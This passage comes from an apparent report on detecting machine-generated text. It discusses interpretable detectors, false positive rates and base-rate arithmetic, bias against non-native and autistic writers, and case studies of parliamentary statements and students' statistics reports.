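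Madler's multiple-choice questions are probably the easiest features to check, because anyone can read a conclusion and see whether it restates the thesis. Two people independently answered 20 of the questions for 12 posts. They gave the same answer 94% of the time and agreed with the LLM about 95% of the time. The test was small, and both people had ties to Madler's company, but it suggests careful readers understand the questions.

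However, the LLM's answers are less stable than a word count. When Gemini scored the same posts again, about 11% of its answers changed. A user can check each answer but can't follow how the answers led to the verdict, because the decision rule combines them in many boosted trees.

Understanding the features also does not guarantee better decisions. A fluent explanation with quotations could make people more confident in a wrong verdict. A researcher could test this by showing people correct and incorrect verdicts, some with explanations and some without. Explanations help if people reject more of the wrong verdicts without rejecting more of the right ones. Asking people whether the explanations were clear would not measure whether their decisions improved.

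Clear explanations can also help people avoid detection by showing them what to change. Suvanto and colleagues call this a paradox of interpretability, because a detector also needs those explanations to be trusted. They expect the risk to be smaller when a verdict depends on many weak signals, as in their classifier. Relying on many signals also makes each verdict harder to explain.

A school could use a neural detector for accuracy and a readable one for explanations, but it would have to keep their results apart. If the neural detector flags an essay and a teacher tells the student that the sentences are too similar in length, that may not be why the detector flagged it. The readable detector's measurements are separate evidence with their own error rates, and the student should hear both results, even when they disagree.

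## Judging texts of unknown origin

A teacher may run a detector to find out whether an LLM wrote a particular essay, while a researcher may run one to estimate how much of a collection is machine-generated. The researcher's task is easier because the researcher can adjust the estimate for the expected number of false positives without identifying them, whereas the teacher has to decide about a single essay.

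### What a flag means for one text

Suppose 100 essays out of 1,000 are machine-generated, and the teacher's detector has a false positive rate of 6.03% and a false negative rate of 2.03%, as Pudasaini and colleagues' SVM did on PAN. It flags about 98 of the 100 machine texts and 54 of the 900 human texts, so 64% of its flags are correct. If the false positive rate were instead 74%, as it was for the same team's random forest on COLING, the detector would flag about 666 human texts with the same 98 machine texts, and only 13% of its flags would be correct.

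The same calculation is shorter in odds:

Odds after a flag = odds before it × (1 − FNR) ÷ FPR

For the SVM, a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 16, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1.8 to 1. For the random forest it multiplies them by only 1.3, so a flag hardly changes what the teacher should believe. The result also depends on how common machine text was to begin with:

| Share of machine texts | Correct flags, FPR 6.03% | Correct flags, FPR 74% |
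|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 13% |
| 30% | 87% | 36% |
| 50% | 94% | 57% |

A teacher seldom knows what share of the essays is machine-generated, so it is sensible to try several values. If the share is 10%, for example, the false positive rate must be below about 0.6% for 95% of flags to be correct.

A pass seems more reliable, since only about two of the 848 essays that the SVM passes are machine texts. But that figure is right only if the SVM's false negative rate is the same for the LLM the student used. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained detectors on essays by one OpenAI model at a time. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and similar models generally performed poorly on essays by GPT-5.

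An average FPR also hides differences between writers. If errors were independent, a student who wrote ten honest essays would have a 46% chance of being flagged at least once by the SVM. But people have lasting writing habits, so a detector is likely to flag some students repeatedly and others never. The relevant FPR for an accused student is therefore the rate among people who write similarly.

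### What feature contributions add

A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI detector can provide no comparable evidence. A list of feature contributions explains only the detector's score.

An accused writer can check the list of features for errors. The submission form may have deleted the paragraph breaks, or the software may have counted a bulleted list as one long sentence. A reviewer can disregard features that the assignment required, and can measure the listed features in work that the student wrote under supervision.

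Suvanto and colleagues' classifier for parliamentary texts adds up weights for words and pairs of neighbouring words, and labels a text machine-generated if the sum is zero or more. One machine-written passage about Britain's role in international discussions scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, so the full name accounted for about a third of the original score. If a civil servant had written the passage, a reviewer could ask whether a style guide required the full name. Replacing six more words lowered the score to 2.9, which was still high enough for the passage to be labelled machine-generated.

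The feature contributions show how the detector reached its result, so a reviewer who takes them as confirmation that a flagged essay is machine-generated is counting the same evidence twice. An unusual style doesn't prove machine authorship.

New evidence has to come from outside the finished text. Hao recommends using keystroke logs or recordings of the writing session where available, and comparing take-home essays with writing done in class. People who compose at a keyboard pause, go back and revise, leaving traces that are mostly missing when someone pastes or copies out a finished text. Suppose an essay has the kind of edit history that is five times as common among students who wrote their own work as among those who didn't. That history would cut the odds that the essay is machine-generated, after the SVM has flagged it, from 1.8:1 to 0.36:1, or a probability of 27%. Pudasaini and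 colleagues likewise want institutions to forbid automatic punishment based on a detector's score.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by US eighth-graders.

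This result mainly concerned detectors that use word probabilities. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), the TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, probably because people with a limited English vocabulary tend to choose common words. The two groups of writers also differed in age and task, so language background may not explain the whole gap.

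Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, replied with a larger study in 2024. Jiang, who led it, says their detectors identified ChatGPT's GRE essays with nearly 100% accuracy. Co-author Hao reports that carefully developed detectors did not necessarily disadvantage non-native writers. The two studies are compatible because Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on unfamiliar essays, while the ETS team built detectors for a single exam and had plenty of genuine essays from both native and non-native writers. The ETS study shows that bias is avoidable in a controlled exam, but not that the general detectors schools buy are free of it.

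Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared documents by non-native writers with professionally corrected versions of the same documents, to avoid comparing different groups of people. The documents, mostly research manuscripts and admission essays, came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. For the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates on the unedited versions ranged from 0.0% to 100% across 13 detectors. The four detectors that rely directly on word statistics each flagged at least 99.8% of the unedited versions.

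Those extreme rates are weak evidence about non-native writers, because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores and applied the same cut-off of 0.5. They also tested no machine-generated texts, so a detector that flagged nobody may have been unable to detect any machine-generated text.

Comparing each text before and after editing is more informative. Editing lowered one trained classifier's FPR from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised the FPR of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Both versions had the same author and content, and editing barely changed average sentence length (24.4 to 23.5 words) or Flesch-Kincaid grade (14.5 to 14.4). Hiring an editor could therefore lead one detector to flag a writer's text and another to clear it. None of the 13 detectors uses named features such as sentence length or noun share, so anyone building a detector that does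 would have to repeat the test.

Chambers and Kelley used 59,947 Reddit posts to test whether OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 was biased against autistic writers. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When the researchers dropped posts shorter than 300 words and cut the rest to that length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. That difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five posts in 1,000, and the researchers had to infer from the forum which writers were autistic. Variation in sentence length, which many feature-based detectors use, did not help predict this detector's scores.

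Formal academic prose by any human writer may be mistaken for machine text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because their style is formulaic. Including similar prose in the training data seems to help. A classifier of statistics writing, described below, had expert articles in its training data and misclassified only one of 73 others as machine text.

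A builder can check for bias by measuring the FPR separately for each group of writers at the fixed cut-off. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers on human-computer interaction, gives a reason to include people who write non-dominant varieties of a language among these groups. Small samples give imprecise estimates. For example, a measured FPR of 10% on 91 essays is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

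### Texts that people and LLMs wrote together

A student might ask a chatbot for an outline, a translation, better wording or a whole essay. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that "LLM-generated text" has no clear definition, and that vague definitions have made benchmarks inconsistent. A school therefore has to decide which kinds of help it forbids before it can judge whether a detector was right to flag an essay. A detector trained only on fully human and fully machine-written texts has not been trained to separate permitted help from forbidden help.

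Machine editing can even make a text look more human. Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. Vocabulary size affected these detectors' results more than whether a machine had edited the text.

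Hao knows of no generally applicable method that reliably identifies mixed texts. Exams with a few fixed questions are a partial exception, because the examiners can generate perhaps 200 essays for each question and search each submission for passages that overlap with them. A reviewer can then read and judge each overlapping passage, much like a plagiarism match. But in Hao's example, much of the shared wording seems to restate the exam question, as an honest candidate might, so the examiners should exclude that wording first.

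### Correcting the flagged share of a collection

The share of texts that a detector flags in a collection is a mixture of correct flags and false positives. If s is the true share of machine texts, then

Flagged share = s × (1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR

and solving for s gives

s = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the example of 1,000 essays, the SVM flagged 15.2%, about one and a half times the true share of 10%. The correction gives (0.152 − 0.0603) ÷ (1 − 0.0203 − 0.0603), or 10%.

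In principle, the correction also works for the random forest with the 74% FPR, but an error of one percentage point in the assumed FPR moves the estimate by about four points, compared with one point for the SVM. If the flagged share is lower than the FPR, the formula gives a negative number. This can happen by chance when machine text is rare, but a clearly negative result means that the FPR doesn't suit the collection.

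As with setting a cut-off, the FPR should therefore come from similar texts written before people had chatbots.

### Parliamentary texts

Suvanto and colleagues used this approach in their study of written statements to the British parliament and motions in the Swedish one. For training, they took 1,400 older texts in each language, had Google's Gemini summarise each one, and had an LLM write a new text from the summary. The classifier, trained on individual paragraphs, classified test paragraphs with 95.0% accuracy in English and 97.2% in Swedish, with false positive rates of 6.2% and 4.3%. The accuracy is probably a little too high, because they split the data by paragraph, so parts of one text could be in both the training and test sets.

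They then classified 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts dated from 2021 to April 2026, first as whole texts and then paragraph by paragraph. In the paragraph-level test, one flagged paragraph was enough to flag the whole text, so a human text had more chances of being flagged by mistake. At a false positive rate of 6.2%, a human text with ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of being flagged if the errors were independent. The team therefore counted only paragraphs whose scores were far from zero.

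| Year (Swedish session starting that year) | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 6.47% | 9.43% |
| 2026, to April | 2.12% | 15.45% | – | – |

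The first row is an estimate of the FPR, because those texts predate ChatGPT. Suvanto and colleagues compare later years with it but don't apply the correction. If the classifier misses no texts with a machine paragraph, the corrected British share for 2026 is (0.1545 − 0.0235) ÷ (1 − 0.0235), or 13.4%. The same calculation gives 8.5% for the latest Swedish session. If the classifier misses half of these texts, the shares are about 27% and 17%. Nobody has measured how many it misses in real parliamentary texts, so 13.4% and 8.5% are best read as minimum estimates that assume a constant FPR.

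The British FPR may have varied a little. Nearly all the statements from 2022 also predate ChatGPT, yet the paragraph rate was higher than in 2021. The difference is only about nine statements and could be due to chance. Using 2022 as the baseline would lower the British minimum for 2026 to 12.4%.

The jump in whole British texts is uncertain because, at the usual pace of about 790 statements a year, 2.12% of four months' output is only five or six statements. The paragraph rates are better evidence because they rose every year and rest on more texts. The team also searched for chatbot names and related terms and found no disclosures of LLM use.

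### Students' statistics reports

In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) measured how style changed across 1,619 reports written for one introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. They did not estimate how many of the reports were machine-generated. Students chose from the same four datasets throughout, which removes many other reasons for their writing to change.

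The researchers used linear discriminant analysis on 66 of Biber's features to separate student reports from 2021 and 2022, articles by statisticians, and text by four LLMs. The classifier correctly classified 1,462 of the 1,470 test texts (99.46%). LLMs wrote 83% of the test texts, so always answering "LLM" would have been right 83% of the time. None of the 170 student reports in the test set was mistaken for machine text, but the true false positive rate could still be nearly 2%.

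The comparison was also easier than judging a real report. The LLMs had continued research articles from many fields, so the classifier could partly rely on the difference between a research article and a class assignment. Colando and colleagues acknowledge that students would use other prompts and might only ask an LLM to tidy a draft.

Reports from 2024 and 2025 moved towards a mixture of LLM and expert style, and very few looked fully like either. Present participles rose by 0.93 standard deviations, average word length by 0.89 and nominalisations by 0.41. The experts used passives without an agent more than the LLMs did, but these became less common in the reports, so the students were probably not just learning to write like statisticians. The verb "enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, and "underscore" from none to 35.

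To find out where the change was greatest, the researchers cut each report into fifths and calculated the average probability that each part belonged with the older student reports:

| Part of the report | 2021–2022 | 2024–2025 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (introduction) | 32.6% | 26.9% | −5.7 | −17.5% |
| Second (data) | 91.5% | 85.6% | −5.9 | −6.4% |
| Third (methods) | 97.2% | 93.5% | −3.7 | −3.8% |
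| Fourth (results) | 94.3% | 87.5% | −6.8 | −7.2% |
| Last (discussion) | 75.2% | 61.0% | −14.2 | −18.8% |

Colando and colleagues conclude that introductions and conclusions changed most. This is clear for conclusions, but introductions stand out only in relative terms, since they started from a low value. Even before ChatGPT, the classifier usually assigned students' introductions to one of the other two classes, because an introduction differs from the rest of a report. An extract may therefore be misclassified because of the section it comes from.

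Students' use of LLMs most likely explains the overall change, as the researchers say. But an average can't show whether a few students handed in whole machine-written reports or many students had an LLM polish a few sentences.

### When human writing changes

Machine-like features can become more common because more people use LLMs, or because people pick up the habits of LLMs from what they read. If people's own writing becomes more machine-like, a detector's false positive rate rises, and a rate measured on texts from 2021 will be too low for newer texts.

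In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reported on a study of 18,989 research abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they rose only from 0.9 to 1.3, which could be chance. Fırat Mıhcı, who wrote the study, argues that rewritten machine text is recorded as human writing and then distorts what later detectors learn. TechRadar gives no title or journal for the study, so its methods are hard to check. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai and probably has a commercial interest in the subject.

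Better-documented research confirms that certain words have become more common. In *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 terms in six scholarly databases. Between 2022 and 2024, use of "delve" increased by about 1,500%, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of 'flowery language' in journal abstracts* describes an estimate that authors used LLMs to process at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Such estimates compare word frequencies with those predicted from earlier years and attribute the excess to LLMs. They need no labelled machine texts, but they go wrong if people who don't use LLMs have adopted the same words.

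In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often in research abstracts soon after researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT in early 2024. "Significant", which attracts less attention, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors now select or edit LLM output. Colando and colleagues cite a similar pattern in British psychology students' reports, where the use of eight such words rose sharply from 2023 to 2024 and fell in 2025. A detector that relies on words widely known as signs of LLM use will therefore go out of date quickly.

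Published abstracts may contain LLM text, so this evidence doesn't prove that people write differently when they work alone. Unscripted speech is a better test. In science and technology podcasts, words associated with LLMs have become moderately more common since 2022, while their ordinary synonyms show no consistent change. The increase could be an early sign of LLMs influencing people, or part of a change in language that was already under way.

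In research papers, changes in topic may be a bigger problem for detectors than changes in style. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) compared sentences from 2025 that its detectors classified as human with human writing from 2020, and found that they differed mainly in topic, with AI agents replacing reinforcement learning, for example. Any change in style was too small to measure alongside the change in topic. A detector trained only on older human texts may classify writing on new topics as machine-generated, so its estimate of the share of machine text may rise even if the true share is constant.

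A builder can update the FPR by collecting new human texts under supervision, such as essays that students write in class without a chatbot. Where that is impossible, the builder can calculate how far the FPR would have to rise to change the conclusion. If the FPR for British parliamentary statements had doubled since 2021, the minimum estimate for 2026 would fall from 13.4% to 11.3%. The FPR would have to be more than six times as high to explain the whole increase.
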